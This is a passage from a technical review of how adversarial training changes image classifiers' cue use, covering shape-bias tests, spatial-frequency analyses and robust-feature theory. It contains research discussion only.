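Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training would affect neither cue, because its purpose is to resist imperceptible changes. To validate REFINED-BIAS, they listed the effect they expected from each of five kinds of training and checked whether the test results matched. They therefore counted the null result for adversarial training as a success for their test and called the shift on cue-conflict images counterintuitive.

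This reasoning is circular, because the question is whether adversarial training changes cue use. A method can have effects its designers never intended, and Zhang and Zhu reported this one in 2019 without using cue-conflict images. The null result is still a real measurement, but it can't show that REFINED-BIAS is the better test of robust models.

Another possible problem is that robust models are less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the ResNet-50s that Kim and colleagues tested, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. A robust model might therefore score lower on both because it recognises fewer objects overall. At L2 epsilon 3, shape and texture sensitivity are each about 12% lower than in the standard model, while ordinary accuracy is about 17% lower.

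Lower accuracy explains only part of the result. If it reduced sensitivity to shape and to texture by the same proportion, shape preference would stay the same, so any shift toward shape would still raise it. Lower accuracy also can't easily explain the model trained at L2 epsilon 0.5, which classifies ordinary photographs almost as well as the standard model but has lower shape sensitivity. This evidence suggests that the model became no better at recognising an object from its contours alone.

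The scores also vary in ways that the budget doesn't explain. The models at L2 epsilon 0.05 and 0.1 had almost the same training, but their shape sensitivities are 0.668 and 0.509. That gap is larger than the one between the standard model and the model at epsilon 5. Each budget has only one model, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. Small differences between individual models therefore mean little.

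The choice of classes also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the robust models did differ significantly from the standard one (p = 0.006). None of the other four kinds of training had a significant effect on those classes. The researchers take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but the null result may therefore not apply to objects in general.

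The shape images in REFINED-BIAS consist of thin white lines. If robust models rely less on fine detail, they could be at a disadvantage on these drawings even if they use shape well in photographs. REFINED-BIAS therefore gives good evidence that adversarial training doesn't improve the recognition of isolated contours, but weaker evidence about what robust models do when shape and texture appear together.

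### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this research's premise that standard convolutional networks prefer texture. They point out that cue-conflict images have texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives the texture class more area and a stronger signal. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each class's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

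Doshi and colleagues' results support the objection about the background. When they removed the texture outside the object's outline, shape-bias scores rose consistently across the 86 networks they tested. Part of robust models' higher shape bias might therefore come from responding less strongly to the textured background.

A network may follow texture in a cue-conflict image just because the texture stands out, so Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes, most of which a standard ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They divided each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, then used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs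 to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and either chose a class name from an alphabetical list or pressed a button to mark the image as unclear. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
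|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with much of the texture removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe, with longer training and heavier alteration of the training images, made the same architecture much less vulnerable to shuffling.

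The comparison is uneven, however, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the edge structure. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Burgert and colleagues tested how much the straight lines between shuffled patches matter by drawing only those lines on intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The lines cause much of the drop in score, but not all of it.

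The study includes no robust models. It challenges the claim that standard networks prefer texture, which is separate from the claim that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Even if standard networks already depend on local shape, adversarial training could increase that dependence. In the shuffling tests by Zhang and Zhu and by Chen and colleagues, most of the robust networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones.

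Kim and colleagues applied this suppression test to their 12 robust ResNet-50s and found a significant difference from the standard model (p = 2.04e-06). They found no significant difference (p = 0.469) on images by Tartaglini and colleagues, who filled silhouettes with textures and left the background without any. The apparent difference between robust and standard models therefore depends on the test, and better-controlled images don't consistently confirm the large shift seen on cue-conflict images.

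### Local contours and configural shape

Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of shape information in *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*. Local shape features include the curvature of a contour, while configural shape comes from the spatial relationships between such features. In a bear, for example, the roundness of an ear is local, and the arrangement of the ears, back and legs is configural. A network can use local contours well without using their arrangement.

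Baker and colleagues examined this distinction in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two older convolutional networks, on silhouettes, outline figures, glass figurines and silhouettes filled with another object's texture. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the networks did poorly on all four. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks can encode short edge segments and the relations between them but don't appear to represent global shape at all.

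The unfamiliar look of such images could also explain the poor results. Baker and Elder (2022) devised a more direct test. They cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. These "Frankenstein" silhouettes keep most local contours but have the wrong overall shape. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, people did much worse on them than on intact silhouettes, while networks did about equally well on both. Attempts to train the networks to use global shape failed.

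Doshi and colleagues note two weaknesses in the test. Flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle changes in the arrangement of parts. They therefore designed a test with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces depict a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that creates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for each arrangement of the pieces. The researchers combined the two estimates so that the pieces came to depict one animal in each arrangement. Both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so a network can't tell them apart by texture, colour or any detail within a single piece.

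The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network identifies both pictures correctly. For N pairs, with f as the network's answer, it is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)} \wedge f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

where x is a picture, y is its correct class, and the indicator equals 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A network that identifies the wolf but calls the elephant a bear gets no credit. The test uses nine animal classes, so random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a network ignores texture.

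Doshi and colleagues tested the 86 models on 72 pairs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a standard vision transformer 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer trained on images and their captions, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same as the standard transformer's. The best models scored nearly as high as people.

A network might also solve the anagrams using only features at the joins between pieces. To check this, the researchers tested BagNets, which classify an image from patches at most 33 pixels wide. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features at the joins are not enough to solve the anagrams.

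The robust models in the study were ResNet-50s trained with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Their shape bias rose with the budget, but their configural shape score did not. Training on stylized images likewise raised shape bias with little or no effect on the configural score. Across all 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in configural scores.

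With 72 pairs, the test could miss a small improvement, since each pair counts for 1.4 points and a score near 17% has a sampling error of about 4 points. Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the models' scores correlated with the original ones at r = 0.99. Models trained with large perturbation budgets are also less accurate overall, which might hide some improvement. But lower accuracy can't explain why scores stay flat up to L2 epsilon 0.5, because ordinary accuracy hardly falls over that range while shape bias nearly doubles.

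The standard ResNet-50's internal responses also suggest that it depends on parts more than on their arrangement. Doshi and colleagues compared its responses within pairs of pictures that showed either different animals made from the same pieces or the same animal made from different pieces. In every layer, the responses were more alike when the pieces matched than when the animal did. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model, the pieces mattered more in the early layers, but the animal mattered more by the final layers.

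These results suggest another reading of the patch-shuffling tests. Shuffling a photograph separates an object's parts, but it also cuts the object's contours. If robust networks rely on longer stretches of contour than standard networks do, they would lose more accuracy even if neither kind used the arrangement of parts. Chen and colleagues' finding that the robust ResNet-50 recognised silhouettes better is ambiguous in the same way, because Baker and Elder's networks recognised silhouettes about as well when the overall shape was wrong as when it was right.

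## Which spatial frequencies do adversarially trained models use?

Robust models classify mainly by low spatial frequencies and make almost no use of the highest ones. The evidence for this doesn't come from cue-conflict images, so objections to those images don't affect it. On CIFAR-10's small images, robust models need hardly anything finer than eight cycles across the image, but on more detailed images they also depend on middle frequencies.

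Some tests add noise at a given frequency and measure how much it disturbs the model. Others remove or replace the image's own content at that frequency, which shows whether the model was using it. The two kinds of test can give different results. Natural images have high power at low frequencies, so a little low-frequency noise may not harm a model that depends on those frequencies. High-frequency noise can disrupt a model even if it gets little useful information from fine detail.

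### Adding noise at one frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, devised the Fourier heat map, which shows how often a model fails when a single wave covers the image. For an image X, the altered version is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of total size 1 whose frequency and direction depend on i and j, v is the strength of the noise, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The researchers add the same wave to many test images, record the error rate, and plot it as one coloured point at position (i, j). They then repeat this for every other wave. The finished map has the lowest frequencies in the middle and the highest at the edges.

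One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on images with random noise. It added waves of different frequencies to 1,000 test images. Each wave had an L2 norm of 4, which changes a typical pixel value by at least 16 brightness levels, twice the usual limit for attacks on this dataset. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network withstood high-frequency waves far better but did slightly worse than the standard one at the very lowest frequencies. The network trained on random noise showed the same pattern.

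A second test used random noise limited to a band of frequencies. The narrowest low-frequency band contained only average brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction, so the noise looked like a tint or a gradual change in lighting. The standard network's error rate on images with this noise was less than half that of the other two networks. The other two did much better than the standard network when the noise contained only high frequencies.

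This is what one would expect if robust networks relied more on low frequencies, but a noise test alone can't establish that, because a network can be most easily disturbed at low frequencies and still depend heavily on high ones. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Their heat map for a standard ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet showed that low-frequency waves harmed it most. Yet when they removed the higher frequencies from the test images, leaving only waves of up to 16 cycles in each direction, its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 18.4%.

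The heat maps also provide little evidence about adversarially trained models on full-sized photographs. Yin and colleagues made ImageNet maps only for a standard network and two trained on images altered in non-adversarial ways.

### Removing the high frequencies

Low-pass filtering tests more directly which frequencies a model uses. Researchers measure accuracy on images that keep only the lowest frequencies, then add higher ones step by step. If accuracy levels off early, the model doesn't need the finer detail added after that point.

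Huang, Lin and colleagues used three ResNet-18s on each dataset: a standard model, a robust model, and one trained only on images with their high frequencies removed. The filter keeps a square of the lowest frequencies. Keeping half the frequency range in each direction preserves up to 8 cycles per image on CIFAR, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and up to 16 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | All frequencies | Lowest half in each direction | Lowest quarter in each direction |
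|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.4% | 46.7% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass images | 92.0% | 91.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 82.0% | 78.6% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.0% | 45.5% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass images | 67.9% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 60.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass images | 55.8% | 56.8% | 5.0% |
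| Tiny ImageNet | Robust | 46.6% | 32.2% | 15.0% |

With half the frequency range, the robust network keeps 96% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49% and 61% for the standard network. Although the robust network is less accurate on ordinary images, it has higher absolute accuracy on every filtered set in the table, so its advantage can't come from dividing by a lower starting accuracy.

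On Tiny ImageNet, the robust network keeps only 69% of its accuracy when limited to the lower half of the frequency range. The images are twice as wide and come from 200 classes, which seem to require more detail to tell apart. Robust models can fairly be called "low-frequency" compared with standard ones, but on this dataset the robust network still gets much of its accuracy from frequencies above 16 cycles.

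The network trained on low-pass images classifies 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from the lowest half of the frequency range, so those frequencies contain nearly all the information the task requires. The standard network does badly on the same images because it never learned to classify images without fine detail. With only the lowest quarter, however, the robust network is 12 points more accurate than even the network trained on low-pass images. Adversarial training seems to have made it better at using the coarsest structure.

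Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute robust networks' lower accuracy on ordinary photographs to their underuse of high frequencies. Their evidence is that a standard network with a moderately narrow filter (80.6%) scores about the same on CIFAR-10 as the robust network with no filter (82.0%). This match is weak evidence, because some filter width will always reduce the standard network's accuracy to the robust one's level. The network trained on low-pass images still scored 92.0%. Training without high frequencies therefore appears to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy by two or three points, compared with the robust network's loss of twelve.

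An earlier experiment with a smaller network gave a similar result. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found that the accuracy of a robust ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 76.7% to 74.2% when they removed the upper half of the frequency range.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran the filter test on ImageNet, where they compared standard and robust versions of 14 architectures. For each image a model classified correctly, they looked for the narrowest low-pass filter that left the answer correct. They averaged these widths to get what they call the frequency bias:

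$$f_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \min f_c(x_i)$$

Here N′ is the number of correctly classified images and $f_c(x_i)$ is a filter width at which the model still classifies image $x_i$ correctly. A lower value means that the model needs less detail. The robust version had the lower value in every architecture. These are some of the results, with the last four rows showing transformers:

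| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| Swin-S | 30.5 | 21.6 |
| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 |

The shift ranges from 10% for XCiT-L to 29% for ResNet-50 and Swin-S. Architecture and the rest of the training recipe also matter, since the standard Swin-L needs no more detail than the robust ResNet-101 and less than the robust XCiT-L.

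The averages probably overstate the shift, because each covers only the images that the model classifies correctly. Robust models classify fewer correctly, 66% for Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 compared with 76% for the standard one. If the images they miss require fine detail, their average will be lower even if they process the remaining images in the same way as standard models.

Unlike a low-pass test, a high-pass test can show whether a model ignores high frequencies or uses them as a backup. Gavrikov and Keuper ran both tests on their 48 ResNet-50s. They filtered ImageNet photographs to keep 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the spectrum, divided each model's accuracy on the filtered images by its ordinary accuracy, and averaged the results over the four cutoffs. The robust models could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone.

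Standard models also recognised few images from the high frequencies, with even the best of the 48 averaging only 9%. Adversarial training therefore removes an ability that was already small, and it has a larger effect on how well a model recognises images that lack fine detail. The high frequencies do contain useful information. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on severely high-pass filtered ImageNet photographs, it classified more than half of them correctly, although people could see almost nothing in them. Networks trained on ordinary photographs seem to use such detail mostly in combination with coarser structure.

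The filter tests are not enough to show that adversarial training makes models favour shape, though Liu and colleagues and Huang, Lin and colleagues both draw that conclusion from them. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's models, shape bias and accuracy on low-pass images tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.66. But the model trained on stylized images, which had the highest shape bias, kept only 56% of its accuracy on low-pass images, while the standard model kept 63%.

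### Hybrid images

A model might fail on filtered images only because they look unfamiliar. To avoid removing a frequency band, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from a different class. The two bands then indicated different classes, as shape and texture do in a cue-conflict image.

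To make such a hybrid, they take the Fourier transforms of both images, written with a tilde, and combine them with a mask M:

$$\tilde{I}_{\text{hybrid}} = \tilde{I}_{\text{low}} \odot M + \tilde{I}_{\text{high}} \odot (1-M), \qquad M(f) = \begin{cases}1, & \lVert f\rVert \le f_{\text{mix}}\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication. The frequency components at or below the mixing frequency $f_{\text{mix}}$ come from the first image, and those above it come from the second. The inverse Fourier transform converts the result back into an image.

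When the mixing frequency is very low, the hybrid is almost entirely the second image, and a competent model gives that image's class. As the mixing frequency rises, the model switches to the first image's class. The reversal frequency is the point at which the model gives the two classes equally often. A model with a low reversal frequency needs only the coarse structure of the first image to give its class, even when all the finer detail comes from the second image.

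Li and colleagues first tried this on a ResNet-18 whose representations of greyscale CIFAR-10 images were trained to resemble recordings from mouse visual cortex. They express frequencies as a fraction of the highest that the image can hold along one side, which is 16 cycles. The reversal frequency, where the network switches to the low-frequency image, was 0.528 (about 8.4 cycles) for the ordinary network and 0.371 (about 5.9 cycles) for the one trained with mouse data.

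They then tested models trained to resist attacks or corruptions, most of them from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, all seven adversarially trained models had lower reversal frequencies than the standard models. On ImageNet, both adversarially trained models had lower reversal frequencies than the one standard model tested. Models trained to withstand common corruptions also shifted towards low frequencies on both datasets, so adversarial training isn't the only way to produce this preference.

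Like shape bias, the reversal frequency excludes images that the model assigns to neither class, so it shows only which frequency band the model favours when the two bands indicate different classes. The filter tests show how much a model can recognise from one band alone.

### The frequencies that attacks change

Attacking a model is another way to find out which frequencies it relies on, because the Fourier transform of the perturbation shows which frequencies the attack changed most.

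Yin and colleagues found that attacks on their standard CIFAR-10 network spread about evenly over all frequencies. Attacks on the adversarially trained network concentrated on low frequencies, and the spectrum of these attacks resembled that of natural images.

Li and colleagues reduced this spectrum to one number, the half-power frequency. For each of 1,000 images, they ran several attacks that aimed at a fixed wrong class, kept the smallest alteration that succeeded, and calculated the frequency below which half of that alteration's power lies. Using the smallest successful alteration let them compare every model at the point where its answer was just about to change, however large an alteration that required.

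Frequencies here are fractions of the sampling frequency, which is one cycle per pixel. Half of an attack's power lies below its half-power frequency. This would be 0.40 for an attack with power spread evenly across the spectrum, because a circle of that radius covers half of the spectrum. The ordinary greyscale CIFAR-10 network had a value of 0.442, so attacks on it were weighted towards fine detail, while the network trained with mouse data had a value of 0.316. On colour CIFAR-10 images, every robust model had a lower half-power frequency than the standard models. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models with lower values tended to require larger attacks to fool them.

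These numbers are only comparable within the same dataset and architecture. Another standard network, a VGG-19 trained on greyscale Tiny ImageNet, also had a half-power frequency of 0.316. More generally, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* finds that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that their frequency pattern differs sharply between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet.

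The spectrum also shows only where an attack's power lies, and some of that power may be harmless. To find which frequencies do the damage, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters of increasing width to attacked CIFAR-10 images. For standard convolutional networks, accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter widened, then fell to zero as it let through the attack's higher frequencies. For robust networks, accuracy rose and levelled off without a sharp drop. It was already lower on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies, so the harmful part of the attack was at lower frequencies than for standard networks.

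Standard transformers behaved partly like robust convolutional networks in this test. Attacks had already lowered their accuracy by 10 to 20 points at low and middle frequencies, compared with clean images. A model is therefore not necessarily robust just because attacks on it act at low frequencies.

On ImageNet, the difference between standard and robust models may lie more in the middle of the spectrum. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared attacks on a standard and a robust ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. The attack on the standard ViT had less high-frequency content than the attack on a standard CIFAR-10 model, but more middle-frequency content than the attack on the robust ViT. The analysis rescales each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so it compares how the attacks distribute their power across frequencies and does not measure their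 total strength.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, give another reason not to divide the spectrum into only low and high. They measured attacks in octaves, bands in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. Their networks were trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, without adversarial training. In the networks that imitated later visual areas, attacks shifted towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56 cycles, and away from the band from 7 to 14 cycles and the highest octave. If robust models have a similarly uneven profile, a single number such as the half-power frequency would hide it.

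### L2 and L-infinity budgets

The shift towards low frequencies occurs under both kinds of perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues trained their own robust models at L-infinity 4/255. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, studied ImageNet models trained at L2 epsilon 3, using a method that doesn't require a finished attack. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and applied the Fourier transform to it, which gives the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in each wave. The share of sensitivity at a distance k from zero frequency is

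$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

where F is the transform of the gradient and r(u, v) is the wave's frequency, rounded to a whole number. There are more waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so a model equally sensitive to every wave would have a share that rises with k over most of the range. Standard ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range, with peaks at medium and high frequencies. In the robust models, sensitivity was concentrated at low frequencies in spite of the smaller number of waves there.

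Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50s include models trained under both norms, and neither group could recognise much from high frequencies. Nearly all the robust models scored close to zero, so this comparison can't rule out a modest difference between the norms.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the L2 and L-infinity norms to have similar effects. The Fourier transform preserves L2 size, so a wave of a given strength uses the same amount of an L2 budget at any frequency. An L-infinity attack uses the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square wave that jumps between two values. The square wave still has 81% of its power at the original frequency, with the rest at higher frequencies. The L-infinity limit therefore adds some fine detail to an attack but leaves most of its power at the frequencies the model is sensitive to. Shao and colleagues obtained much the same frequency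 profiles from L2 and L-infinity attacks on their networks, but they varied only the attack used to measure a model, not the one used to train it.

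## Why does adversarial training change which cues a model uses?

Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint cues. To base its answers on a faint pattern, a classifier must give that pattern a large weight, which also amplifies whatever an attacker adds. Many faint patterns in photographs are fine details, which would explain why robust models rely more on low frequencies. This argument is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for deep networks. It is less certain that relying on low frequencies leads a model to rely on shape.

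### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value of an image x by a weight and adds up the results to get w·x. It predicts class +1 if the sum is positive and class −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin y(w·x) is positive whenever the prediction is right.

An attacker who adds δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Among all changes of a given L2 size, the one that points directly against the weights does the most damage, so the worst-case margin is

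$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$$

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The loss of margin is the same for every image. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₂ subtracted from every margin. For an L-infinity budget, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show that the attacker moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The penalty is then ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

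The Fourier transform connects this penalty to spatial frequency. For an image of N by N pixels, dividing the transform by N makes it preserve both w·x and ‖w‖₂. The classifier can then be described by one weight per wave instead of one per pixel, and the penalty stays the same:

$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{u,v}|\hat w(u,v)|^2}$$

For a weight of a given size, the attack thus removes the same amount of margin at every frequency. But a wave needs a larger weight to supply the same margin if its average strength differs less between the classes. Suppose a wave's strength averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other. To supply an average margin of 1 by itself, the wave needs a weight of 1/μ, and the attack then removes ε/μ. If ε is 0.3, the attack removes 0.3 when μ is 1, but it removes 3 when μ is 0.1, which is three times the margin the wave supplied.

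The L2 limit therefore favours strong signals, whatever their frequency. It favours low frequencies in natural images because most of their energy is there. High-frequency patterns can be so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale their high-pass filtered photographs to make them properly visible.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each image has only two features. The low-frequency feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The high-frequency feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The high-frequency feature is a tenth as strong but more reliable, because it varies less relative to the difference between the classes.

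If a classifier uses one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the variation follows a normal distribution, its accuracy under attack is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Budget (L2 epsilon) | Low-frequency feature alone | High-frequency feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | nearly 100% |
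| 0.05 | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 91.9% | nearly 0% |

The high-frequency feature is the better choice up to an epsilon of about 0.06, and the low-frequency feature is better above that. At 0.3, the attacker can reverse the high-frequency feature in almost every image.

A classifier can also combine the two features. The linear classifier that is most accurate without an attacker gives the high-frequency feature 62.5 times the weight of the low-frequency one. It classifies nearly all unaltered images correctly but gets nearly all of them wrong under attack at epsilon 0.3. The classifier with the highest accuracy at epsilon 0.3 gives the high-frequency feature about 0.35 times the weight of the low-frequency one. Its accuracy is 92.4% under attack and 98.1% on unaltered images.

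The example reproduces two findings about real robust models: they are less accurate on ordinary images, and their cue use shifts further as the perturbation budget grows. But it favours low frequencies only because its high-frequency feature is, by assumption, the faint one. Making the low-frequency feature faint instead would reverse the preference.

Adversarial training doesn't always change the result, even for linear classifiers. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) considers training images that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The classifier that withstands the largest L2 attack on all of them is the one with the smallest ‖w‖₂ among those that give every image a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent without adversarial training eventually finds this classifier, up to a scaling of its weights. Adversarial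 training therefore matters more when the allowed attack is too large for any classifier to withstand on every image, as at epsilon 0.3 in the example.

Architecture also affects which cues a model uses. When a linear classifier is built as a convolutional network, ordinary gradient descent favours weights concentrated on a few frequencies. Faghri and colleagues show that this protects against attacks whose size is limited at each frequency, rather than by L2 norm.

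Many deep networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As Mądry and colleagues note, this makes the output a piecewise linear function of the pixels. Within one piece, the gradient with respect to the pixels takes the place of w, but an attack can move the input into another piece, where the gradient is different. The linear formula can therefore suggest which cues adversarial training discourages in a deep network, but it can't predict how much the network's reliance on them will change.

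### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a similar argument about deep networks. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

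$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted alterations, and the infimum is the worst result the attacker can cause. In the worked example, the high-frequency feature has a usefulness of 0.98 and the low-frequency one 0.89. At epsilon 0.3 these fall to −1.96 and 0.63, so only the low-frequency feature is robust. Standard training uses both robust and non-robust features because it rewards anything that predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features because an attacker can make them predict the wrong label.

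To test whether standard networks really learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels looked wrong. They made a small adversarial change to each image so that a standard network assigned it a different class, then used that class as the label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

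| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify the dogs in the test set as cats. The network scored 43.7% on ten classes, so it must have learned from the small alterations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class.

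The researchers also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the photograph. Standard training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance to adversarial attacks. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

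They also worked out a case that they could solve mathematically, with two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means. Standard training learns the true covariance matrix Σ∗, which describes how much the features vary. For small enough L2 budgets, adversarial training learns the same means but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

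I is the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally, and 1/λ tends to grow with the budget. The classifier then treats every feature as noisier than it is, and the change is proportionally greatest for the least noisy features. In the worked example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 raises the variance of the low-frequency feature from 0.25 to 0.43 and that of the high-frequency feature from 0.0004 to 0.11. The high-frequency feature's relative weight falls from 62.5 to 0.4, close to the earlier result.

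*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes parts of this account. It tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classifier training, using networks trained on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary classifier training with robust features reached 88% of the accuracy it achieved with full images, compared with 65% for non-robust features. When a diffusion model learned from the images without labels and a simple classifier then used its internal responses, the figures were 86% and 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That doesn't contradict the explanation of cue use, because the robust models discussed here are trained as classifiers and could use those shortcuts if they weren't trained adversarially.

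A more serious problem with the robust-image experiment is that standard training on these images gives only limited robustness against stronger attacks, as Li and colleagues found. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 2.0% for such training at epsilon 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Removing non-robust features from the training images is therefore no substitute for adversarial training. That paper also argues that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one network without using any feature of the data, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for.

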